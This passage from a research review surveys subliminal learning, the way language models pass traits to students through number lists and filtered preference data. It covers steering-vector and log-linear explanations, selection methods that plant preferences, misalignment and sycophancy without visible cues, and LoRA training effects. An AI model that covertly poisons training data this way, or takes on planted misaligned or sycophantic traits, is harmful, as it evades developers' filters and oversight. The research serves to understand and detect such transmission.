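If the student learns the vector itself, it should be able to learn one that doesn't represent anything. Blank and colleagues tested this by steering Qwen with random vectors and having it write 100,000 lists with each vector. They did the same with randomly chosen sparse autoencoder features and with vectors for styles such as pirate speech and Shakespearean English.

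Students learned all of these vectors. Within 1,000 steps, the cosine between the student's change and the teacher's vector exceeded 0.5 in every case, including for random vectors. The students also became better at predicting text from the steered model. But they showed a trait only when the vector strongly produced that trait in the teacher. Vectors for baby talk and Gen-Z slang, which had changed fewer than 20% of the teacher's answers, had little effect on the students' behaviour.

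Blank and colleagues call the general process steering vector distillation. Subliminal learning is the special case in which the vector has a meaning that the data doesn't reveal.

In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) show that a teacher's number lists can transmit detailed information. They trained a vector to make a model give a chosen answer, such as "owl", or repeat a chosen sentence, such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". They added this vector to the teacher's activations across a band of layers while the teacher wrote the lists. Animal preferences transferred in all four models tested, whereas prompted teachers produced clear transfer only in Qwen. The chosen sentences also became more probable in the students, though their probabilities stayed low.

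The student's activations changed most in the layers where the experimenters had steered the teacher. When they steered a different band of layers, the largest change moved with it. When they subtracted the vector instead of adding it, the student generally changed in the opposite direction.

Morgulis and Hewitt also recovered the vector from the lists. They froze the original model and trained a single added vector to predict the numbers. In Qwen, the trained vector's cosine similarity with the teacher's vector averaged 0.80 for owls and 0.97 for the sentence "AI is superior to humans", but only 0.16 for a sentence about the world ending. Two random vectors in a model of this size typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. The lists can therefore be used to identify a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, although not equally well for every vector.

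### Predicting which traits transfer

The account predicts that a trait won't transfer if its steering vector can't produce it. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals. For each one, they added the teacher's vector to the original model and recorded how often the model named the animal at the best steering strength. They also trained a student on lists from the prompted teacher and recorded how often it named the animal. In Qwen, the two rates had a correlation of 0.752. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never made the model name those animals, and none of the four preferences transferred.

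They found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Very strong steering can make a model answer any question with the animal's name, so for these two models they counted only steering strengths at which the model rarely named the animal as its least favourite.

A teacher instructed to love frogs can still express that preference when asked, because it can attend to the instruction. The vector captures only the instruction's average effect on activations during number requests, and this average evidently contains little of the preference for frogs, so the student may learn the vector accurately and still not prefer frogs.

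How often the untrained model names an animal probably doesn't determine whether a preference for that animal transfers. Before training, Qwen named dogs in 10.1% of answers and cats in 2.0%, but in the original experiments the preference for cats transferred and the preference for dogs didn't.

Tang and colleagues tested a similar prediction. They fine-tuned 102 copies of Pythia-160M as teachers that preferred dogs, some much more strongly than others. How well a teacher's vector could steer the original model had a rank correlation of 0.796 with transfer, slightly lower than the 0.859 for the strength of the teacher's own preference. Once they accounted for the strength of that preference, they detected no link between steering and transfer.

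This doesn't refute the prediction of Blank and colleagues, because all 102 teachers had the same trait. The strength of the teacher's preference can explain why one dog-loving teacher is more effective than another. It is much less likely to explain differences between animals when the teachers are prompted, because the instruction alone almost always made Qwen name the right animal in the tests by Hu and colleagues.

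However, a weak vector can't explain every failure. Some of Hu and colleagues' lists produced transfer only after the group changed how the student trained, even though the teacher's vector stayed the same. Measuring how well the vectors steer in those cases would show whether the first students had failed to learn a meaningful vector.

### Why the vector works mainly in one model

If the traces in the numbers are model-specific, one model's cat vector should help predict that model's lists but not another's. Blank and colleagues measured the benefit as the fraction by which a vector lowers the loss, so the fall from 0.7273 to 0.6823 is a reduction of 6.2%. They calculated vectors for four animals and six emotions in both Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo 3 7B, then steered each model with its own vectors while it predicted text from both models.

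The vectors reliably lowered the loss on text from the same model, but OLMo's vectors raised it on Qwen's numbers. Neither model acquired a preference for cats, dogs or tigers when trained on the other's lists. Even within the Qwen2.5 family, students of other sizes changed their preference for cats by only −3.7 to +0.7 percentage points after training on the 7B teacher's cat lists, while 7B students averaged 67.7%. These tests could have missed effects as small as those that Tang and colleagues found between different models.

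OLMo's vectors also had no effect on the loss for Qwen's ordinary text. This is harder to explain, because that text openly expressed the trait, and a vector that represents happiness in OLMo should help predict cheerful text from any model. Perhaps differences in style between the two models hid the benefit. The vectors did carry over between two versions of OLMo 3 7B. The Instruct version's vectors lowered its loss by 61.3% on its own ordinary text and by 57.3% on text from the Think version. They also lowered its loss on numbers, though by less.

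### Love of cats, or just cats?

A vector for the topic of cats might be enough to make a student appear to love cats. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher instructed to hate cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named cats in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. When asked which animal they hated, two of the three students almost never named cats, and the third named them 60% of the time.

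Qwen3-VL may already tend to describe cats as lovable. Making cats more prominent would then produce statements of love for cats, whatever the teacher's attitude. This might also be why the student model in Blank and colleagues' experiment never named cats as its least favourite animal, so that result doesn't show that the student learned an attitude.

The teacher's attitude mattered more for other traits. Students named crimson as their favourite colour 65% of the time when their teacher loved it and 3% of the time when their teacher hated it. Amjith and colleagues also found the attitude in the students' weights. For each of 12,688 English words, they measured how strongly the LoRA update writes along the direction that represents the word. The highest-scoring word was "disgusting" for all 19 students of teachers that hated their trait, including the cat students. So the number lists convey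 the attitude even when the students' answers don't reflect it.

### Do students of prompted teachers learn a vector?

Hadley and Gultepe agree that students of steered teachers learn the teacher's vector, but they argue that students of prompted teachers do not. They trained both kinds of student on 30,000 lists each, using Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. To make a vector for cats, they recorded the model's activations after the request "Tell me about cat" and subtracted the average over 55 animals.

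They then averaged each student's change in activations over 512 neutral lists and measured its cosine similarity to the vector at every layer. For students of steered teachers, the similarity peaked sharply at the layer where they had steered the teacher, layer 14 in Gemma and layer 21 in Llama. For students of prompted teachers, it had no sharp peak and rose only slightly in the last few layers. These students still acquired the preference, and the Llama students named the target animal almost every time.

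The two kinds of change also promoted different words. The change in steered students promoted words such as "Cats" and "CAT". In prompted students, most of the words were unrelated to the animal, although the list for Gemma's cat student included "adorable" and "foxes".

In a second test, Hadley and Gultepe froze the model and trained a single added vector on the lists. This produced an even stronger preference than LoRA when the lists came from steered teachers, but no reliable preference when they came from prompted teachers. In preliminary experiments, Morgulis and Hewitt's recovery method also failed on lists from prompted teachers. Hadley and Gultepe conclude that the lists encode both the trait and how the experimenter gave it to the teacher. A system prompt changes attention and activations in every layer, and one vector may be too simple to imitate all of those changes.

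The first test conflicts with the results of Blank and colleagues less than it seems to, because the two groups compared their students to different vectors.

| | Blank and colleagues | Hadley and Gultepe | Amjith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 2B, Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
| Source of the comparison vector | Instruction to love the animal, minus a neutral prompt | Request to describe the animal, minus the average for 55 animals | Instruction to love the animal or colour, minus no instruction |
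| Where they measured the student's change | Marker that opens the reply | Numbers in the list | Text of the prompt |
| Result for prompted teachers | Strong similarity, with controls near 0.1 | No peak, slight similarity in the last layers | Cosine of 0.63, or 0.31 after centring |

Hadley and Gultepe compared each steered student with the exact vector used to generate its data. They compared each prompted student with a vector from a different prompt, which played no part in producing its lists. The two prompts also differed in content, since one asked the model to describe cats and the other told it to love them.

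Subtracting the average can also make the cosine small. If the effects of two love instructions have a cosine of 0.93, in the middle of the range that Amjith and colleagues found, only about 7% of the squared length of each effect is specific to its animal. The cat instruction's own effect would then have a cosine of only about 0.26 with the cat-specific part, so a student that had learned the instruction's vector perfectly could look almost unrelated to cats by this measure.

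Where the measurement is taken may also contribute. Nief and colleagues found that, in Qwen, the trained changes were needed at only one word of the system prompt. If Llama students also change mainly at the prompt, an average over the numbers in the reply would miss most of the change.

The second test is a more serious objection because it doesn't depend on a comparison vector. One possible answer is that a vector trained on the lists has to fit everything the instruction does to the numbers. The teacher's vector accounted for only about a third of that effect in Qwen, so the best single vector for predicting numbers could be quite different from the one that produces the preference. LoRA can fit the rest by other means. The average of its many changes could then include a vector that produces much of the preference, even though training one vector alone doesn't find it. This would also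 be consistent with the finding that removing the student's vector removes only part of the preference.

Hadley and Gultepe strengthened transfer by adding noise to the weights. This result doesn't favour either explanation, because Blank and colleagues also hold that the traces in the numbers are meaningless outside the model that generated them. The added noise could make the same vector leave larger traces.

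Hadley and Gultepe also looked for the vector in the untrained model as it processed lists from steered teachers. They found no sign of the animal in its activations, which may be why *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* reported no resemblance between a vector built from number lists and one for liking the animal. But the model's gradients, which give the direction in which training on the lists would push the activations, did align with the vector, clearly in Gemma and more weakly in Llama. With prompted teachers, Hadley and Gultepe found no sign of the animal in either activations or gradients, but Blank and colleagues found a small alignment in Qwen when they compared the gradients with the instruction's own vector.

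The two groups' work overlaps most closely in Llama 3.1 8B. Blank and colleagues passed on a preference for tigers in that model through paraphrased text from a prompted teacher. Adding or removing the vectors had the effects they expected. Nobody has run those tests on Llama students trained on number lists like those of Hadley and Gultepe. If removing such a student's average change left its preference intact, the steering account would fail for that model, regardless of the cosines.

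## Can many weak correlations add up to a trait?

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, by Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues, offers an explanation that uses only the probabilities a model gives to replies, whereas the dispute over steering vectors concerns what happens inside the model. The paper treats an instruction such as "you love owls" as a direction in an abstract space, and each training example as a vector in that space. Most examples point slightly toward or away from any given trait. If enough of them point slightly toward it, training on them should move the model much as the instruction would. The argument does not require the data to be numbers or to come from a teacher model, so the group also used it to plant traits with ordinary text.

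### A table of log-probabilities

Imagine a table with a row for every possible instruction s and a column for every combination of a request p and a reply r. Each cell holds log P(r | p, s), the log-probability of that reply to that request when the model has that instruction. Log-linearity is the approximation

log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s)·ψ(p, r),

where φ(s) is a list of d numbers that depends only on the instruction, and ψ(p, r) is a list of d numbers that depends only on the request and reply. The formula holds exactly when the table has a rank of at most d, which means that every row is a weighted sum of the same d rows. A model has low logit rank if a fairly small d gives a good approximation. (This rank describes the model's outputs and is unrelated to the rank of a LoRA update.)

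Any table fits the formula if d is as large as the table's number of rows. Number lists and answers about animals could then use separate dimensions, and training on one would not affect the other. If d is small, they have to share dimensions.

Because of the transformer's architecture, something close to the formula always holds for a single next token, since a logit is the inner product of the last activations and the token's output vector. It may not hold for longer replies, because the activations change with every token. According to *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of slides from a Stanford reading group, the full table of a transformer can have a high rank in the worst case.

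*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) measured how well low-rank tables approximate a language model's outputs. Golowich, Liu and Shetty took up to 10,000 openings and 10,000 continuations from a text collection, joined every opening to every continuation, and recorded the model's scores for 50 likely next tokens. In a wide range of models, low-rank tables approximated the results well, and the error fell as a power law as the rank increased. The pattern was absent in untrained models and appeared early in pretraining. They could also generate a coherent reply to a prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

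In OLMo-7B, the singular values, which measure how much each further dimension contributes, fell as a power law with an exponent of about 0.54. A power law has no cut-off beyond which the remaining dimensions stop mattering. If this one held throughout, the thousandth value would still be about 2.5% of the first. Aden-Ali and colleagues suggest thinking of d as roughly 10,000, but tables with 10,000 rows can't test this figure, because their rank can't exceed 10,000. The error left by the approximation matters because instructions change number lists so little. In Hu and colleagues' data, the instruction behind the lists lowered the average loss by only about 0.1, and an approximation that works well for ordinary text could miss an effect of this size.

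### Why training might act like an instruction

Write φ(∅) for the model's position with no instruction, and let v = φ(s) − φ(∅). Then the instruction changes the log-probability of a reply by

log P(r | p, s) − log P(r | p, ∅) ≈ v·ψ(p, r).

We call this the example's push toward the trait. The reply "I really love owls" has a large push toward loving owls, while a list of numbers has a tiny push that can be positive or negative.

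Fine-tuning on n examples raises the sum of their log-probabilities, computed without an instruction. This sum is about φ(∅)·Σψ(pᵢ, rᵢ). Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that training leaves the reply vectors ψ almost unchanged and mainly moves φ(∅). The sum rises fastest when φ(∅) moves along Σψ(pᵢ, rᵢ). The inner product of this movement with v is proportional to the total push from all the examples, so if the total is positive, the model moves partly in the direction of the instruction.

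Experiments support log-linearity, at least as an approximation. The idea that training changes φ(∅) but not ψ is a working hypothesis. The same hypothesis includes a stronger claim, that different models have roughly the same reply vectors. The argument needs this claim only when the data comes from another model.

The derivation also assumes that all log-probabilities can rise together, although probabilities must add up to one. Golowich and colleagues' version for whole replies avoids this by making the probability proportional to exp(φ·ψ). Each example then moves the model along the example's reply vector minus the average vector of the replies the model would have written itself. For data from a prompted teacher, the expected push is still positive because it equals the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the teacher and the original model in both directions.

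### How small pushes add up

Suppose 10,000 number lists push toward the trait by 0.05 on average, varying randomly from list to list with a standard deviation of 1. A single list then points toward the trait about 52% of the time, so inspecting it would reveal almost nothing. Together, the lists have an expected push of 500, while their random variation partly cancels, leaving noise of only about 100. With 100 lists, the expected push would be 5, smaller than the noise of about 10.

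Even with 10,000 lists, most of the movement is unrelated to the trait. If v has length 1 and the lists vary equally in 10,000 dimensions, the random movement is about 100 × √10,000 = 10,000 long. The total movement then has a cosine of 0.05 with v, as weak as the alignments in the digit experiments.

Whether the student names owls depends on how this movement changes the score for that answer. Let u be the vector, also of length 1, for answering "owl" rather than another animal. If u has a cosine of 0.5 with v, the steady part of the movement raises the score by 250, and the random part changes it by about 100 in either direction. If the cosine is 0.1, the steady part adds only 50 while the random part stays at about 100, so the preference could easily fail to appear or could reverse. More data helps because the steady part grows faster than the random part. Real lists don't vary equally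 in every direction, but the example shows how a trait could be present in the data and still fail to appear in the student.

### Choosing ordinary data

A dataset with no average push toward a trait still contains many examples with a positive push. If 10,000 examples have an average push of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the top 5% average about 2.06 and total about 1,030. Training on only those 500 examples would give twice the total push of the 10,000 lists above.

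Logit-linear selection (LLS) does this with preference data, in which each item is a request with a preferred reply r⁺ and a rejected reply r⁻. Developers use such data to make models more helpful, often through direct preference optimization (DPO). Shetty, in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, gives its loss as

−log σ(β[h(r⁺) − h(r⁻)]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point, and h(r) is the change in the reply's log-probability since training began. Training therefore raises the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

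LLS gives each pair the score

w = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)].

For example, a teacher might give the two replies log-probabilities of −40 and −42 without an instruction, and −39.5 and −42.5 when told to love owls. The gap grows from 2 to 3, so the score w is 1. Under log-linearity, w ≈ v·(ψ(p, r⁺) − ψ(p, r⁻)). The first DPO step moves φ(∅) along the same difference of reply vectors, so w measures how far that step goes toward the trait. The argument is cleaner for preference pairs than for number lists because both replies answer the same request, so the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one cancels.

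In principle the method also works on single replies, but Aden-Ali and colleagues expect it to be less effective there because replies in an ordinary fine-tuning dataset tend to share the direction of whatever the dataset teaches. The differences between paired replies vary more.

Their experiments used OLMo2-7B-Instruct to score Tulu 2.5, a standard preference dataset. They divided the scores by reply length, discarded negative ones, kept the top tenth and removed examples directly related to the trait. Students then trained on the rest with no instruction. Shetty describes three kinds of trait:

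- The instruction for animals was to love one and bring it up in everything. The group removed every example that mentioned the animal, then counted mentions in 100 answers to each of ten general-knowledge questions. One student, asked about budgeting, warned of "the elephant in the bushes", meaning large unexpected bills.
- The instruction for languages was to reply only in a particular language, whatever the language of the request. The training data was entirely in English, and the group counted replies in the target language.
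- The third instruction described an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity. A language model judged how many of the student's answers were misaligned.

Students acquired all three kinds of behaviour. Later groups repeated the result with a smaller teacher, OLMo-2-1B. Hu and colleagues selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs for sycophancy and for a wish to harm humans, and both traits increased more in students trained on the selected pairs than in students trained on randomly chosen ones. A forum post, *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank*, reports that training on the top 5% of pairs produced a preference for owls.

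Shetty also states a theorem, which assumes that the teacher is close to the student's starting model, that log-linearity holds approximately with fixed reply vectors, and that these vectors meet some mild conditions. Under these assumptions, any student that nearly minimises the DPO loss on the selected pairs changes its preferences between paired replies in a way that correlates with the instruction's effect. The theorem covers only the pairs in the dataset, much as the gradient theorem guarantees improvement only on the teacher's own training loss. Extending it to questions about animals again requires the shared dimensions.

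The same post tested whether the argument applies to number lists. Each DPO pair used a list from the cat-loving teacher as the preferred reply and a list from the original model as the rejected one. Students trained on about 26,000 pairs stayed near their original preference for cats, but those trained on about 250,000 pairs acquired the teacher's preference. This would happen if each pair gave only a small push, so that many pairs were needed to overcome the noise.

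### Why does selected data work on other models?

The traits also transferred when Hu and colleagues trained four other models (Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Rnj-1) on the pairs that OLMo-2-1B had selected. By contrast, traits passed through number lists usually transfer strongly only to copies of the model that generated the lists.

If all models had the same reply vectors, both kinds of data should transfer, and a list that points toward owls in Qwen would also point toward owls in OLMo. The steering experiments of Blank, Bhatia and colleagues contradict this, since steering OLMo with its own vectors for a trait made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. So the vectors are not shared for number lists, at least in the small part of each vector that carries the trait.

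It could still hold for ordinary text. An instruction to love elephants might favour replies with vivid comparisons or a warm tone, even if they mention no animals. Most models would connect these features with the instruction because they learned from similar text, but that text wouldn't give them a shared link between elephants and the digit 4. On this view, LLS picks up weak associations in meaning that a keyword filter misses, whereas the links in number lists arose by chance in one model. Log-linearity can describe both kinds of link, but it doesn't predict which will transfer.

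*Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports a similar pattern without selection. Training on normal-looking replies to open-ended requests gave Qwen3 14B, OLMo2 13B and Gemma3 4B a preference for a chosen leader, place or religion. The paper does not call this strictly subliminal, because the replies still contain associations with the target. Training on pro-Stalin data sometimes produced a love of Lenin instead, which would be expected if the data conveyed a cluster of related meanings.

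Researchers could test this explanation without training anything, by having several unrelated models score the same preference pairs and the same pairs of number lists for one instruction. If it is right, the models' scores should agree substantially on the preference pairs and hardly at all on the number lists.

### Labels from a biased judge

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) applied almost the same score to lists of numbers. A neutral Qwen2.5-7B student generated five lists for each request. A second copy of Qwen, the judge, scored each list by how much an instruction to love an animal raised its log-probability. The list with the largest rise became the preferred reply, and the one with the smallest became the rejected reply. The student then trained on 30,000 of these pairs with DPO, or on 10,000 preferred lists with ordinary fine-tuning.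 For comparison, the group trained other students with the two labels swapped.

The table shows how often a student trained on the judge's labels gave the animal a higher probability than a student trained on swapped labels, across variations of a multiple-choice question. If the labels had no effect, the expected figure would be 50%.

| Training | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on one list per request | 70% | 96% | 84% |
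| DPO, judge scores by log-probability | 82% | 96% | 52% |
| DPO, judge asked which list it prefers | 0% | 12% | 34% |

The first two rows mostly support the log-linear account. None of the lists came from a source with the trait, so the bias must come from the selection. For cats and lions, DPO also shifted the probabilities much more than ordinary fine-tuning did, and swapping the labels reduced the preference below that of a control student. The results are less certain than the percentages suggest, because the questions are rewordings of one another and all go to the same two students.

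Magistrali and colleagues describe the labels as a channel that carries one bit per example. In this experiment, however, the judge chose a best and a worst list out of five, which allows 20 outcomes, or about 4.3 bits. The students trained with ordinary fine-tuning received only the lists the judge chose, without labels.

The panda result is harder to explain. Most of the direction for loving pandas may lie in dimensions along which number lists barely vary, so choosing among lists can't move a student far along them, whichever lists the judge picks.

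For the last row, the group told the judge to choose the list that better reflected its "inner preferences". The results were worse than chance, and for cats they were entirely reversed. Log-linearity doesn't predict transfer here, because a model's stated choice between two lists doesn't have to follow the change in their log-probabilities. Using a fine-tuned judge with the same instruction raised the figures to 84% for lions and 62% for pandas, but the figure for cats was still only 2%. Most real judges give their verdicts as text, so the strong results for log-probability scores may overstate the practical risk.

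### Sycophancy without selection

Weak correlations can also add up when nobody intends it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how OLMo-3-7B became sycophantic. They asked models 1,000 factual questions that all of them could answer, then objected to the correct answer in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" OLMo-3-7B changed to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

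The DPO data contains almost nothing that resembles this behaviour. Only 4% of it is multi-turn conversations. The user raises a factual correction in only 11 examples, and the model doesn't give in in any of them. A language model found agreement with the user's views in 5.9% of preferred replies and 6.4% of rejected ones. In half of the data, however, Qwen3-32B wrote all the preferred replies and Qwen3-0.6B wrote all the rejected ones, and the larger model is 22.5 times as sycophantic. Training on this half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels reduced the rate to 0.6%.

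This transfer fits the log-linear account well. If one model writes every preferred reply and another writes every rejected one, each pair should push the student slightly toward whatever distinguishes the first model from the second. The effect grew with the amount of data, from 14% after 10,000 pairs to 27% after 50,000 and 33% after 100,000. The student and the teachers came from different families, as in the LLS experiments with ordinary text.

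The group trained 15 students with different pairs of teachers and found that the logarithm of the ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Some of this may reflect the teachers' size or quality. Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B (5.3% compared with 6.7%), yet preferring the 14B model's replies raised the student's rate to 24.5%, while preferring the 4B model's lowered it to 6.6%. But sycophancy seems to matter as well as size, because OLMo-2-7B is more sycophantic than OLMo-2-32B, and preferring the smaller model's replies produced the more sycophantic student (17.9% compared with 11.9%).

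LLS did badly on this data. It scored pairs using an instruction to yield to social pressure. Students trained on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs were less than 3 percentage points more sycophantic than students trained on random pairs, and with OLMo's usual training settings there was no difference. The same method worked on Tulu 2.5. Blank, Ying and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread across the whole dataset. In log-linear terms, selection gains little if every pair pushes the model by about the same amount.

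The scores might also have measured the wrong direction. On a separate set of questions, the instruction raised the rate at which the starting model changed its answers from 22.6% to only 38.6%, and its other effects on replies may have dominated the scores. The pairs' average score would help settle this. If the instruction represents the trait the student learns, the average should be clearly positive for the original labels, and individual scores should vary little around it.

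### Recovering an instruction from the data

If training on a dataset resembles adding an instruction, it should be possible to find an instruction that has the same effect. Hu and colleagues built SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization) to search for one. It is the procedure that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists, and it works as follows:

1. It replaces the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and trains them to predict the data, leaving the model's weights fixed.
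2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt, so that the model puts the trained vectors into words.
3. It builds up this description sentence by sentence. In each round it samples 16 continuations of each of the four best descriptions so far, places them in the system prompt, and keeps the four that best predict a batch of 256 examples.

The adjustable vectors are essential. Seven methods that search directly for words or tokens never named the animal in 20 runs each. Several found gibberish strings that predicted the lists better than Qwen's default prompt, so text can fit the data well without being a readable description.

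The group replaced the prediction loss with the DPO loss to recover prompts from the preference pairs selected by LLS. Another language model read each recovered prompt and guessed how the data would change a model's behaviour. For almost every student model, at least one of three runs produced a prompt that revealed the trait, but prompts from random pairs almost never did. Qwen2.5-7B was used to recover one prompt from pairs that OLMo-2-1B had selected, and it described an entity whose purpose is to spread misery. The selected pairs evidently point toward a similar instruction in both models.

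These results support the idea that an instruction leaves a recoverable direction in the data, but they don't require log-linearity. Hu and colleagues prove, for any set of distributions, that the original instruction best predicts a prompted teacher's data. They prove a similar result for preference pairs, also without using log-linearity, for a version of DPO in which each pair has a probability of being correctly labelled instead of a firm label. If that probability is σ(βw), the instruction used for selection minimises the loss because it reproduces the probability for every pair.

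SALVE also exposes a weakness in the account. It recovered the trait from number lists that had barely changed the student when it was fine-tuned on them, including lists from two Llama models. The lists must have pushed toward the trait, so under the simple version of the argument, ordinary fine-tuning should have moved the student too. The assumption most likely to be wrong is that training mainly moves φ(∅). A fine-tuned student can also fit the lists by changing how it writes numbers, which in log-linear terms changes the vectors ψ for those lists without changing its answers about animals. SALVE cannot do this because it can change only the prompt, not the weights.

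## Why do training settings and prompts change the result?

A student can fit its teacher's lists in many ways, and only some of them give it the teacher's trait. Training settings affect which one it learns, so research groups have reached contradictory conclusions about when subliminal learning happens. Nief and colleagues made the strongest claim in June 2026, calling the effect an artifact of LoRA.

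### Is LoRA the cause?

Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B students on 10,000 lists at a wide range of LoRA ranks and with full fine-tuning. Transfer rose and then fell as the rank increased. Students of a cat-loving teacher named cats in 39% of answers at rank 8 but in less than 2% at ranks 128 and above. Preferences for owls and wolves transferred best at higher ranks than the preference for cats, and no preference transferred with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning failed to transfer traits in three models.

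The group suggests that a student with enough freedom learns the teacher's digit patterns directly, but that at some intermediate ranks it matches the digits by taking on the preference entangled with them.

The experiment's weak point is how it scales the LoRA update. LoRA replaces a frozen matrix W₀ with W₀ + (α/r)BA, where r is the rank and the experimenter chooses α. If α is fixed, α/r shrinks as the rank grows. Nief and colleagues set α equal to r, which keeps the factor at 1, and used a learning rate of 0.0002 at every rank.

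With that choice of α, the best learning rate depends on the rank, as Chen, Villar and Hayou showed in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026). LoRA usually starts with B at zero and A at small random values. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. After a few steps, the entries of B are about η in size. For a layer with n inputs, training has also changed each of the r entries of Ax by about nη, because the small changes to A all push the same way. Multiplying by B adds up r of these entries, so LoRA changes each of the layer's outputs by about

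(α/r) × r × n × η².

If α is fixed, the two r's cancel and the same learning rate works for every rank. If α equals r, the change grows in proportion to the rank, and quadrupling the rank requires half the learning rate. For example, if 0.0002 is right for rank 8, the same learning rate changes a rank-1 student's outputs an eighth as much and a rank-256 student's outputs 32 times as much. The derivation assumes a simplified version of Adam and a single trainable layer, but the best learning rates in the group's experiments followed the same pattern.

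### Tuning the learning rate

Feng and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall at the shared learning rate of 0.0002. They then tried several rates at each rank and kept the one that gave the strongest transfer, leaving out students that had started to produce broken text. The rise disappeared, and with 25,800 lists, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks and fell almost steadily up to rank 256 for cats, owls, dogs and dolphins. Transfer had been weak at low ranks because the shared learning rate was too small for them.

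Choosing the learning rate that maximises transfer shows what can happen, but a developer may see something different, because they would more likely choose the rate at which the model best predicts lists held back from training. When Feng and colleagues chose rates this way, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred best at low ranks, but preferences for owls and dogs transferred little at any rank. The chosen rates were too low to pass on the owl and dog preferences.

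Tuning also made some traits transfer that other groups had given up on. At rank 1, preferences for frogs, rabbits and kangaroos transferred strongly, but only within a narrow range of fairly high learning rates. A preference for leopards still did not transfer reliably.

The frog and rabbit results are a problem for the steering account because, in tests by Blank and colleagues, the teacher's vectors for these animals never made the original model name them. Feng and colleagues used a different measure, counting mentions of the animal in answers to everyday requests. Either the students learned something that the measured vector leaves out, or a vector too weak to change a one-word answer can still make a model mention frogs when describing a perfect weekend. Even with this difference in measures, a trait's failure to transfer at one training setting is weak evidence that it cannot transfer.

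### More lists for higher ranks

The decline at high ranks persisted after the tuning but disappeared with more data. With 10,000 lists, students at ranks 32 and above barely acquired a preference for cats, even at their best learning rates. With 500,000 lists, students at every rank tested acquired it strongly, as did fully fine-tuned students. Fully fine-tuned students needed a million lists to acquire a preference for dogs. Subliminal learning therefore does not require LoRA, although LoRA greatly reduces the amount of data needed.

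A larger dataset also means more training steps, but repeating the same 10,000 lists helped the higher ranks much less than adding new lists, so the extra steps are not the main reason.

More data also increases trait transfer at a low rank. Amjith and colleagues trained rank-8 students of Qwen3-VL and measured how far their representations of unrelated images moved toward images of the trait. For animals and colours, the average shift was 0.8% of the full distance after training on 10,000 lists and 5.4% after training on 100,000.

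Higher ranks don't always require more data, however. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a rank-128 student trained on only 10,000 lists named eagles 72% of the time. The teacher also matters, and a stronger signal in its lists seems to make up for having fewer of them. Morgulis and Hewitt obtained transfer under full fine-tuning with 10,000 lists when they steered the teacher with a trained vector instead of prompting it. Feng and colleagues repeated this and found that transfer didn't depend on rank between 1 and 256. Fully fine-tuned students did somewhat worse than LoRA students for owls and cats, and about as well for dogs.

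### Why would extra freedom hurt?

Nobody has established why higher ranks need more data. Feng and colleagues suggest that the trait is a simple change to the model, and that anything favouring simple changes, which they call regularization, helps it transfer. A low rank rules out complicated changes. More data makes memorising harder, because the student has to store something new for every list, which it can avoid by adopting the teacher's preference.

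They tested the idea by adding weight penalties when training high-rank students. After each training step, an L2 penalty shrinks every LoRA weight by a small percentage, and an L1 penalty moves every weight toward zero by a small fixed amount. Without a penalty, rank-256 students trained on 10,000 lists barely acquired a preference for cats. With an L2 penalty, the students named cats 79% of the time, and with an L1 penalty, 71%.

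The same penalties had little effect on full fine-tuning in a related experiment. A Gemma teacher prompted to love Catholicism answered ordinary requests, and a filter removed answers that referred to this preference. Students named Catholicism in 53% of answers at rank 2, 26% at rank 256 and 14% under full fine-tuning. An L2 penalty raised the rate to 52% at rank 256, but only to 21% under full fine-tuning.

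A mathematical difference between the two penalties may explain this. Consider one change to a weight matrix with size 5 in a single direction, and another with sizes 3 and 4 in two perpendicular directions. An L2 penalty on the full matrix depends on the sum of the squared sizes, which is 25 for both changes. A penalty on the factors B and A depends on the sum of the sizes, which is 5 for the first and 7 for the second, so it favours a change in a single direction. This fits the results of the Catholicism experiment, where the L2 penalty cut the effective number of directions from 9.0 to 1.1 at rank 256 but left it at about 1,000 under full fine-tuning. If this explanation is right, using few directions matters more than keeping the change small.

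A student can take on a trait even when training changes its weights in many directions. Feng and colleagues fully fine-tuned a student on a million lists, after which it named owls 86% of the time. The change to its weights had an effective rank of about 1,900. When they kept only the eight strongest directions in each matrix, the rate fell to 19%. When they enlarged those eight directions to the size of the whole change, it returned to 86%. So the strongest directions do promote owls, but at their trained size they don't produce the full effect without the many weaker ones.

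Sampling noise could also be part of the reason. Chen, Ding and colleagues found that even a single trained vector picks up noise from the teacher's random choices, and a student with more free directions can fit more of that noise. This would explain why high-rank students need more lists, and why they need fewer when the teacher's signal is strong. The divergence-token account explains why new lists help, but it doesn't by itself predict that the number needed depends on the student's rank.

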